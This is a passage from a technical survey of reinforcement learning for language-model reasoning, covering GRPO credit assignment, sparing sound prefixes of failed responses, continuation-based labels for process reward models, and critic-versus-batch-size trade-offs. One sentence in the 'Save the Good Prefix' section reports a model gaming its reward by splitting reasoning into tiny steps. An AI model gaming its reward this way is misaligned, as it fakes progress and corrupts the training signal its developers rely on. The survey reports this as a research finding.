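By step 140, about 60% of the failed responses opened with a correct search, meaning it found the same documents as a successful response. If all the responses in a group had used exactly the same query, the updates to its likelihood would have cancelled out. But the likelihood of the first search fell faster than that of the next action, so the updates evidently didn't cancel. The researchers think unlikely failed responses do the most damage, because improbable tokens have larger gradients.

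One study added a term to the training objective that resists any fall in an action's likelihood, acting only on the tokens responsible for the fall. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average scores rose by 37% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 45% on a 3-billion-parameter one. But the term also protects unsound tokens, and it prevented a collapse that occurred with ordinary GRPO, so the gains don't show how much harm came from penalizing sound steps.

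### Sparing the steps before the first error

A more direct remedy is to find the first mistake in a failed response and treat the steps before it differently. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed responses and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, these steps made up 34% of the response. *InT* (2026) cites earlier findings that failed attempts run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones, so the sound part of a failed response can be long.

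Liu and colleagues also tested whether these openings were useful. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the model failed all 32 attempts from the prompt but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed response. The comparison is uneven because the model had only 32 attempts from the prompt but 32 from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would usually fail 32 times in a row, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A fair control would be 1,024 new attempts from the prompt.

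Their training method uses a process reward model to score each step, and takes the first step below a threshold as the first error. Tokens before the error earn a reward of 0.5 and those after it earn nothing. The method then subtracts the group's average reward per response, counting the partial rewards. If every failed response is sound for 34% of its length, the credits in a group of eight are:

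| Correct responses | Failed response, usual credit | Its sound part, new method | The rest of it, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.59 |
| 1 of 8 | −0.13 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.17 |

The method thus protects sound steps most on hard problems, and it provides a learning signal even when every response fails. For the most capable of their three models, the researchers also set any negative credit on the sound part to zero.

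At first, the model exploited the new reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. To counter this, the researchers stopped rewarding the last stretch before the error. With this change, average accuracy on eight mathematics tests rose from 33.7% with GRPO to 35.4% on one 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.9% to 44.8% on another, and from 36.6% to 38.0% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each training step took about 10% longer.

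The method depends on the process reward model's judgment, which is sometimes wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) adds that dividing a response once, at the first error, doesn't suit responses that change their answer several times. A model may correct a mistake and still fail for another reason.

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also locates the first error, but uses it to score the whole response. When all the responses in a group fail, a language model with a reference solution judges how far each one got before going wrong. Responses that got further receive higher scores, and GRPO proceeds as usual. All steps in a response still share the same credit, so even the mistaken step in the best failed response gets positive credit.

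They compare the two kinds of reward in an exact two-step model. The first step is good with probability $p$, and after a good first step the second is good with probability $q$. A response succeeds only if both steps are good, and a good first step alone earns half a point under their method. With two responses per prompt, the average updates to the log-odds of each good step are:

| | First step | Second step |
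|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,q$ | $\tfrac12\,p\,q(1-q)$ |
| With partial credit | $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)$ | $\tfrac12\,p^2q(1-q)$ |

GRPO makes the good first step more likely on average even when most of the responses that contain it fail. But if $q$ is 10%, it learns that step ten times more slowly than partial credit does. Partial credit slows learning of the second step by a factor of $p$, but Chen and colleagues prove that when $p$ and $q$ both start at one half, the overall success rate is higher with partial credit after every update.

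They applied partial credit only during the first three of twelve training passes through the data. Average accuracy on nine tests was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than with GRPO, depending on the model and the judge, though accuracy was lower on some individual tests. Liu and colleagues tried an earlier version of the method and found it slightly better than GRPO on one model but worse on two models without instruction training.

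### Softer penalties for search agents

With search agents, guessing which steps were useful takes little computation. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, collect all the documents that a group's successful responses retrieved. They then reduce the penalty on each search in a failed response by the share of its documents that are in that collection. If two of a search's three documents are in the collection, the step keeps a third of its penalty. Searches that largely repeat earlier ones keep the full penalty, so the agent can't benefit from repeating a search.

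With a 7-billion-parameter model, 44% of the penalized searches had found only documents from the collection. Human judges considered 89 of 100 such searches helpful. When a language model was used as the judge, the share rated helpful was 83% for such searches and 17% for searches that had found none of the documents.

Wu and colleagues combined the softer penalties with two other changes and measured the overlap in words between the agent's answers and the correct ones:

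| Version | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 |
| Fixed opening marker | 52.6 |
| Fixed marker and softer penalties | 56.3 |
| All three changes | 56.7 |
| Penalties on searches halved regardless of quality | 55.1 |

The last row suggests that much of the benefit comes from smaller penalties in general. Knowing which searches were useful adds only 1.6 points. GRPO's score is low partly because its training collapsed after 58 of 205 steps.

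Every response began its reasoning with the same fixed marker, so the successful and failed responses should have pushed the marker's probability in opposite directions by equal amounts. Instead, the probability fluctuated widely. When the researchers supplied the marker in the prompt and stopped training on it, the agent completed all 205 steps. *R³L* (2026) extends this idea to longer shared openings. Its method retries a failed attempt from the point where it went wrong, then trains only on the parts of the two attempts that differ.

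### When a sound step deserves a penalty

A sound step can still lower the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose the model solves 98 × 102 in 80% of cases. It succeeds 95% of the time after rewriting the product as 100² − 2², and 60% of the time after starting a long multiplication. Both steps are sound, but the long multiplication has an advantage of −0.2. An update based on true advantages would make it less likely, which is the right change if the aim is to get the right answer more often. We therefore can't infer how many of the penalties are undeserved from the share of sound steps in failed responses.

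*TAPO* uses a particularly loose standard, since it counts a step as wrongly penalized if there is any chance of success after it. Even the bad first step in the running example counts as wrongly penalized by that standard, because it leads to success 20% of the time.

Removing the penalty from every sound step in failed responses can bias training. With a baseline of 0.4, a step that leads to success 20% of the time should receive an average credit of −0.2. If a method cancels the step's penalties because it is sound, the step receives 0.2 × 0.6, or +0.12. A step that leads to success 45% of the time but fails the soundness check receives only +0.05. Training would then favor the less successful step, and a larger batch wouldn't correct this. Such methods may still be worth using if they remove more noise than they add bias, or if developers value sound reasoning for its own sake.

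*ForkGRPO* (2026) comes closer to measuring undeserved penalties because it estimates changes in value from continuations. It uses diffusion language models, which fill in text in several places rather than strictly from left to right. Between 8% and 38% of the segments in failed responses raised the estimated chance of success, while 1% to 5% of those in successful responses lowered it. Some of these changes may be sampling error. If the true value stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses four continuations, the estimate after a segment will be higher than the one before it 36% of the time by chance.

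To separate noise from deserved penalties, researchers would need to measure soundness and value independently. They could have people check each step in a set of failed responses for soundness, and sample 256 continuations before and after the step to estimate the change in value. The standard error of that change would be at most 0.044. A sound step that clearly lowers the value deserves its penalty, while one that leaves the value unchanged or raises it is penalized because of what came later.

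The researchers could then train four copies of the same model. One would keep all the penalties, another would drop them for sound steps that didn't lower the value, and a third would drop them for sound steps that did. The fourth would drop the same number of penalties at random, to test whether reducing penalties helps in general. If noise is the problem, dropping penalties for sound steps that didn't lower the value should help more than dropping them at random, and its advantage over ordinary training should shrink as the batch grows. If dropping them for sound steps that did lower the value helps just as much, the benefit comes from rewarding soundness itself or from something else that the usual theory of credit assignment leaves out.

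## Whether a step's success rate shows that the step is sound

A step's success rate estimates its value, which can be low for a sound step and high for a mistaken one. Even so, many process reward models have been trained on labels made by restarting a model after the step and treating a correct final answer as evidence that the step was right. This is cheaper than paying people to read millions of steps and judge their soundness directly.

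### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) set the pattern that later work has often followed:

1. A model writes a response to a problem with a known answer, and the software divides it into steps.
2. At the end of each step, a model called the completer writes $N$ continuations. *Math-Shepherd* used eight.
3. The software counts the continuations that reach the correct answer, $K$, and turns the count into a label.
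4. A process reward model learns to predict the label from the prompt and the steps so far.

The label can be hard or soft:

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }K\ge1\\0&\text{if }K=0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac KN$$

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

Math-Shepherd defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. PPO training with a reward for each step from its process reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the process reward model to pick the best of many responses raised these scores to 89.1% and 43.5%. Those were strong results for a small open model in 2023, though models of that size now solve more than 90% of MATH.

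Recent work still uses labels of this kind. *StepWiser* (2025), for example, trains a judge of reasoning steps on labels that come from final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that the method removes the need for people to label each step but still ties the labels to the final answer. Several recent projects treat the raw labels as noisy and filter or correct them before training.

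### How much of a label is chance

Let $r$ be the probability that a single continuation from the step succeeds. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, give the probability of a positive hard label as

$$P(y^{\text{hard}}=1)=1-(1-r)^N$$

| Success rate $r$ | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
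| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 97% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With eight continuations, a step with a 5% success rate gets a positive label only 34% of the time. This matters most for sound solutions to hard problems. If the success rate stays at 5% through the first five steps of such a solution, all five get positive labels only 0.4% of the time, so at least one sound step would almost always be labeled a mistake.

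The soft label is right on average, and its standard error is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}$. With eight continuations from the same step, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than the success rate. With 128 continuations, it falls to 1.9 points.

More continuations also make the hard label more consistent, but they make a positive label easier to get. A step has an even chance of a positive label if its success rate is 8.3% at $N=8$, or 4.2% at $N=16$. With enough continuations, any step from which success is possible gets a positive label. The bad first step in the running example, which leads to success 20% of the time, would pass 97% of the time at $N=16$. In *Math-Shepherd*'s comparison with human labels, its hard labels were 86% accurate at $N=4$ but less accurate at larger $N$, because more wrong steps passed.

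A positive label based on a single success is weak evidence even about the success rate. Li and colleagues quantify this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If all success rates are equally likely at first, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 25% after one success in sixteen attempts. After eight successes in sixteen, that probability is 1%.

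*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, builds this uncertainty into the process reward model. The model predicts a Beta distribution instead of a single number and is trained to make the observed count likely, so it can distinguish a confident prediction of 50% from a vague one. When it chose among 16 responses to problems with images, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary process reward model. Its ability to find wrong steps stayed about the same, as one would expect if sampling noise were not the main obstacle to judging soundness.

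### Errors that more continuations don't remove

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give two examples of a process reward model misscoring steps after training on uncorrected labels. In one response, the model being evaluated factored 10101 correctly as 3 × 7 × 481 but then treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The process reward model gave this step 89 points out of 100. In another response, it gave only 40 points to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

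The researchers attribute such scores to the completer's behavior. A mistaken step can score well because the completer corrects the mistake, and a sound step can score badly because the completer fails later. Sampling more continuations measures the completer's success rate more precisely, but it can't show whether the step was true.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with human labels from PRM800K, a collection of responses to MATH problems. The hard labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using larger completers or more continuations did not bring the hard labels close to the human ones.

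Whether continuations place the first error too early or too late depends on how hard the problem is for the completer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the first error located by continuations with the one located by people, using 3,400 responses from a test called ProcessBench. Continuations placed the error too early mainly on questions that the completer rarely solved. With the stronger of the two completers examined closely, continuations placed it too late mainly on questions that the completer usually solved, because the completer could recover from the mistake. A completer that is much too strong or much too weak for a problem therefore provides little information about where the reasoning went wrong.

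### Continuations compared with human and model judges

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team use two tests to compare otherwise similar process reward models trained on different kinds of labels. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a response or confirm that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if it does well on both flawed and sound responses. In the other test, the model picks one of eight responses, and its score is how often the chosen response has the correct final answer.

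| Source of the labels | Labeled responses | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, from the Qwen team | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison, because they use the same responses. The judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher overall than the Qwen team's continuation labels, but lower on the easy problems of GSM8K, where the continuation labels scored 74.0, the judge's 60.9 and the human ones 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the continuation labels scored 19.8, the judge's 36.1 and the human ones 44.3. The model trained on the continuation labels also reported nonexistent mistakes in nearly half of the sound responses to Omni-MATH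 problems, as one would expect if the completer often failed after sound steps.

The ranking on ProcessBench partly reflects the test's reliance on human judgments of which steps are wrong. A model that accurately predicts the chance of success loses points whenever that chance disagrees with those judgments. In the best-of-eight test, which depends only on final answers, the model trained on the Qwen team's continuation labels did best. But the differences were small, and none of the four models beat choosing the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

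The team multiplied the step scores together, which put continuation labels at a disadvantage in that test. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that one particular step is correct, but a value already accounts for all the earlier steps. Suppose one response has a value of 0.5 after each of three steps and 1 after the fourth, while another has 0.9 three times and then 0.6. The products are 0.13 and 0.44, so multiplying would favor the second response, even though it is less likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked much better for models trained on continuations, but worse for those trained on human or model judgments.

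A response can also reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. In ProcessBench, 259 responses to Omni-MATH problems do so. The Qwen team's model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 1% of these responses, and its model trained on human labels found it in 28%.

### Correcting the labels

The Qwen team's remedy is to keep a response for training only if the continuations and a model judge agree on where the first error is. In one experiment, about 40% of the responses passed this filter, and training on them gave about the same performance on ProcessBench as training on all the responses with the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on a larger filtered collection reached an F1 score of 73.5. The 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 on the same benchmark, so the continuations probably contributed information that the judge lacked.

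Another approach is to allow for the difficulty of the problem by comparing the success rate after a step with the success rate from the prompt:

$$C_t=\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(x)}$$

In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) label a step correct if a version of this ratio is above 0.5. In the running example, the good first step passes with a ratio of 1.5, and the bad one fails with a ratio of exactly 0.5. A sound step on a hard problem can now pass with a success rate of 5%, provided the rate from the prompt was below 10%. The researchers sample from the prompt until each completer has more than ten successes, so that the ratio isn't mostly due to chance. When a 2-billion-parameter model wrote 128 responses to each MATH problem, a process reward model trained on their 50,000 steps selected correct answers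 38.0% of the time, compared with 34.6% for one trained on the much larger *Math-Shepherd* collection.

SCAN uses a similar ratio, capped at 1, for the steps just before the apparent first error, where misplaced labels are most common. It also drops questions the completer rarely solves. This reduced the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with one completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with another. The resulting process reward model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's model trained on human labels, but its lead came from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, SCAN's model reported an error in nearly half of the sound responses, while the model trained on human labels did so in about one in seven.

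If the completer always corrects a mistake, any ratio of success rates stays near 1 and can't reveal the mistake. Xie and colleagues instead use a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step. If it does, they count the continuation as a failure for that step. With a 14-billion-parameter model as the judge, label accuracy rose from 61% to 71% for one completer and also improved for the others.

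To deal with sound steps from which the completer failed to reach the correct answer, Xie and colleagues then let the process reward model update its own training labels. Wherever its prediction differs from a label by more than a set amount, the prediction replaces the label, and training starts another round. The F1 score on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the check for revisions and 57.4 after the repeated training. Repeated training can correct inconsistent labels, but if the labels are wrong in the same way on all similar steps, the model will learn the error and its predictions will be too close to the labels to replace them. The researchers tested the model only as a judge and for choosing among responses, not in reinforcement learning.

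Raising the threshold for a positive label lowered the F1 score of Li and colleagues' process reward model for problems with images, even though a higher threshold would seem to remove lucky successes. With 16 continuations per step, the score was 65.1 when one success was enough, 64.3 when two were required and 63.0 when three were required. With soft labels, it was 61.5. Zhang and colleagues also got their best results by requiring only one success. A low success rate can mean either a wrong step or a sound step in a hard problem, and a stricter threshold labels more of the sound steps as errors.

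Li and colleagues instead choose which responses to train on. If a share $p$ of a response's steps have positive labels, and $\bar r$ is the average success rate of those steps, its score is

$$\big(p(1-p)+0.05\big)\,\bar r$$

The first factor favors responses that contain both apparently sound and apparently wrong steps, and the second favors those whose positive labels reflect more than luck. Training on the best-scoring tenth of the data gave an F1 score of 65.5, slightly better than training on all of it, while a random tenth gave 62.9. A second model needed the best-scoring quarter to match its result on the full data.

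### Value for training, soundness for judging

A low success rate after a sound step is an error only if the label is meant to measure soundness. The chance of success is the right quantity for reducing the variance of a policy gradient, as VinePPO does. If the model always corrects a certain mistake, that mistake has an advantage of zero. A perfect soundness label that penalized it would bias an update meant to raise the success rate.

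Soft labels are better than hard ones for this purpose, although Li and colleagues and the Qwen team found the reverse when the aim was to detect mistakes. In the running example, the values after the good and bad first steps differ by 0.4. Soft labels preserve this difference on average for any $N$. With hard labels, collecting more continuations shrinks the difference that training needs, from an average of 0.17 at $N=8$ to practically zero at $N=64$, where both steps nearly always pass.

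Labels from a separate completer are less suitable because they measure that completer's chance of success, and even the model's own labels go out of date as it learns. Training also needs the change in value rather than the value itself. Suppose the value is 0.9 and the model adds a sentence that restates the problem. The change in value is zero, but a reward equal to the value would give 0.9 for the sentence and another 0.9 for every repetition. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a compromise by Setlur and colleagues, whose "process advantage verifiers" sum the current model's success rate and the progress that a second, reference model would make from the step.

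A step's success rate is only a proxy for whether its reasoning is sound. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which model continues it. Someone relying on a proof needs to know that 481 is not prime, however often a model would have caught the error in time. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports findings that correctness and value could be unrelated. That is probably too strong as a general claim, since on GSM8K a model trained on the Qwen team's continuation labels found mistakes better than one trained on human labels. The proxy is useful when the model continuing from the step can usually finish a sound solution but seldom rescues a flawed one.

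Some of the disagreement comes from the term "process reward model". *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) distinguished a reward, which measures the quality of the steps so far, from a value, which predicts the outcome. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers still use the term for both, and uses it for the first. *AgentPRM* (2025) chooses the second for agents, because what matters for them is whether a decision brings them closer to their goal.

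The two kinds of labeling error also have different effects when a process reward model selects responses. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that approving wrong steps limits how good the selected responses can be, while rejecting sound ones mainly increases the number of samples needed. Suppose half of all responses are sound. If the model rejects half the sound responses and all the flawed ones, the user waits longer, but every approved response is sound. If it instead approves all the sound responses and half the flawed ones, a third of the approved responses are flawed, and sampling more responses doesn't change that share.

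## Critics against larger batches at equal compute

A critic and a larger batch can both make updates less noisy, and both require extra computation, but only the critic can add bias. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

### Alignment and noise scale

They judge an update by its direction, because the gradient's length has little effect on the updates of popular optimizers such as AdamW. They describe each method by its alignment $c$, the cosine between its average update and the true gradient, and its noise scale $\nu$, the variance of one response's update divided by the squared length of the average update.

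Suppose the average update is $\mu$. In a batch of $B$ responses, the noise cancels on average, so the batch's expected component along the true gradient is $c\lVert\mu\rVert$. But the noise makes the update longer, and its mean squared length is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the first quantity by the square root of the second gives the approximation

$$\mathbb E[\text{cosine with the true gradient}]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

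When $B$ is much smaller than $\nu$, the cosine is about $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$, so quadrupling the number of responses doubles it. When $B$ is much larger than $\nu$, the cosine levels off at $c$.

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO has an alignment of 1. Including each response in its own baseline shortens the average update but doesn't turn it. PPO with bootstrapping has a lower alignment if its critic is imperfect, but it may also have a lower noise scale. Here is an invented case with two versions of PPO:

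| Responses per update | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 4,000) | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.8, ν = 1,000) | PPO, light bootstrapping (c = 0.98, ν = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 16,000 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The heavily bootstrapped critic wins at 100 responses and loses at 16,000. Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

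$$B^*=\frac{r\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-r},\qquad r=\left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2$$

The crossover comes at a batch size of about 4,300 responses for heavy bootstrapping and about 46,500 for light bootstrapping. If a longer task multiplied both noise scales by ten, the crossover batch size would also increase tenfold.

According to the formula, GRPO would need about 250 responses to match the heavily bootstrapped critic with 100, and about 1,900 to match it with 1,000. At 4,300 responses, the critic no longer saves any.

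### The training runs

Wei and colleagues used three kinds of task:

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small two-layer network | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Responses per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
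| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which a motor swings a pole upright and balances it, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated runner moves forward. Both normally reward every action. To imitate outcome rewards, the researchers gave the total of these rewards only at the end. The terminal agents typed commands into a computer, and hidden tests checked the result.

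PPO and GRPO used the same training objective and the same number of responses per update. GRPO usually sampled 16 responses per prompt and PPO sampled one. PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. These values give the final reward a weight of about 0.005%, 14% or 51%, respectively, in the first token's credit. A lower α makes PPO rely more on its critic.

On the language-model tasks, the average test scores were:

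| Task and responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
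| Terminal, 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO, which uses a critic, outperforms GRPO when there are few responses per update. In mathematics, GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at 1,024 responses per update and ties with the other two versions. For terminal agents, the critic adds up to 5.9 points at 512 responses per update and nothing at 2,048. Each terminal result comes from one training run, and its standard error reflects only repeated tests of the finished model, so a second run could easily change the scores by more than the standard error.

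The smallest mathematics batches also put GRPO at an unusual disadvantage. With four responses per update, GRPO sampled two responses to each of two problems. A pair gives no learning signal if both responses succeed or both fail, which happens at least half the time. At least a quarter of these updates would therefore get no signal from either pair, whereas PPO can learn from every response.

### Longer tasks delay the crossover

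The control tasks show the effect of length more directly, because the researchers could change the number of actions and leave the rest of the task alone. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO leads PPO or ties with it, counting a difference of more than two standard errors as a lead:

| Task and actions per episode | Against α = 0.1 | Against α = 0.5 | Against α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
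| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |

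In Pendulum, GRPO overtakes the most heavily bootstrapped critic at 4 episodes per update when each episode has 5 actions, and at 65,536 when each has 200. When the critic bootstraps only lightly, GRPO needs more episodes per update to overtake it, or doesn't overtake it within the range tested, as in the invented case.

With λ = 1, PPO does not bootstrap and uses the critic only as a baseline. Its scores in the control tasks were within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. In these tasks, then, a token-by-token baseline was enough to get the benefit of a lightly bootstrapped critic.

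A more accurate critic didn't necessarily train a better model either. In mathematics, the critic normally saw the reference answer and a solution. By the last token, it explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for a critic that saw neither, but the average test scores of the models they trained differed by at most 0.3 points. The two critics predicted rewards almost equally well near the start of a response, where most of the tokens' effects are still uncertain, so the extra accuracy may have come too late in the response to matter much.

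### Measured noise scales

To test the cosine formula, Wei and colleagues saved the control policies at intervals during training and estimated the true gradient for each from about two million episodes. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ with batches of 65,536, then predicted the cosine at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum, so $c$ and $\nu$ are enough to describe how accuracy improves with batch size.

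In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and with heavy bootstrapping it fell further as training went on. PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic improved neither alignment nor noise scale.

GRPO's noise scale rose steeply with length:

| Actions per episode | HalfCheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144 | 13 |
| 25 | 1,949 | 447 |
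| 200 | 4,032 | 533 |

The noise scale grows much faster between 5 and 25 actions than between 25 and 200, so it does not rise in proportion to episode length. From 5 to 200 actions, a 40-fold increase in length, it grows 28-fold in HalfCheetah and 41-fold in Pendulum. From 25 to 200, it only doubles in HalfCheetah and rises by a fifth in Pendulum.

The signal, measured as the squared length of the true gradient, also grew as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. It doubled in HalfCheetah and became 30 times as large in Pendulum. Multiplying these increases by those in the noise scale implies that the variance of GRPO's update grew about 56-fold in HalfCheetah and more than a thousandfold in Pendulum. This growth doesn't exceed the linear upper limit on variance, since the short episodes were far below it, probably because five actions can hardly change Pendulum's score.

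The policies in Pendulum also came from runs with different batch sizes, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. Nobody has made the same measurements on a language model at several lengths. The language-model scores follow the pattern the formula predicts, but the researchers didn't measure the alignment and noise scale behind them.

### What the critic costs

At the same batch size, PPO needs more compute than GRPO because it also has to train and run a critic. Wei and colleagues estimated how many Nvidia H100 GPU-hours each run would need. For terminal agents, PPO with 128 responses per update and α = 0.5 scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO tied with both versions of PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update had the highest average score and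 used less compute than any run with 4,096.

The 91 GPU-hours don't include pretraining the critic, which took 16,000 responses and about 50 GPU-hours. All the terminal PPO runs shared that pretraining, but a single run on its own would need all of it. Its total would then be about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342.

A more serious problem is that every terminal run made 200 updates, so GRPO was tested with larger batches but not with longer training. With 128 responses per update and 800 updates, it would use as many responses as the 342-hour run and might score higher. The learning rate was also the same at every batch size, although a more accurate update can often support a larger step. The comparison shows that training with a critic works better than GRPO when the batch is small and the number of updates is fixed, but it doesn't show that a critic is better for a small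 compute budget.

In the invented case, the crossover depends on how much compute the critic uses. If the critic adds 30% to the compute for each response, which is within the range implied by the terminal runs at 2,048, GRPO can generate 1.3 responses for each of PPO's. It then overtakes the heavily bootstrapped critic when PPO's batch reaches about 2,700 instead of 4,300.

A critic compares better with a larger batch when responses take more compute to generate, because it adds training but no sampling. Sampling made up about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours for terminal agents. The estimates exclude the processors that ran the agents' commands, and the work those processors do also increases with the number of responses.

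### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most other studies test a single batch size, and several of their results fit the same pattern. With 128 responses per update and light bootstrapping, Hou and colleagues' critic-based method beat GRPO. The two methods were about even for the first 400 updates and separated only later, so a terminal run of 200 updates would have missed such a late difference.

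De Oliveira and colleagues trained every method for a million steps on classical control tasks, and PPO, which uses a critic, beat all the critic-free methods except on CartPole, a short balancing task. GRPO used only eight episodes per update, and by the formula, a critic would be the better choice at that batch size. Qi and colleagues compared methods on open-ended tasks, matching the number of responses but not compute. The critic-based method learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

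Sampling one response per prompt doesn't require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one response per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy with 128 prompts sampled once stayed within half a point of the group method, which sampled 32 prompts four times each with the rest of the training unchanged.

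A batch average is normally a poor baseline because it ignores how hard each prompt is. If the model solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, the mean squared credit is 0.25 with the batch average and 0.09 with each prompt's own value. Sampling four times as many prompts can offset some of this disadvantage. The controlled test may also have favored the batch average. It used 1,460 MATH problems, and Qi and colleagues selected the same number of problems that the same model could already solve. If these were the same problems, the model's success rates on them were probably similar, so one baseline would have suited most of them.

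By contrast, when Hou and colleagues replaced their critic with an average of each prompt's recent rewards, the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. The two studies also differ in how they handle long responses and responses from an out-of-date version of the model, and these details can matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues average each response's update over its tokens, so a long failure counts no more than a short one. When they instead weighted every token in the batch equally, responses grew until 45% of them hit the length limit.

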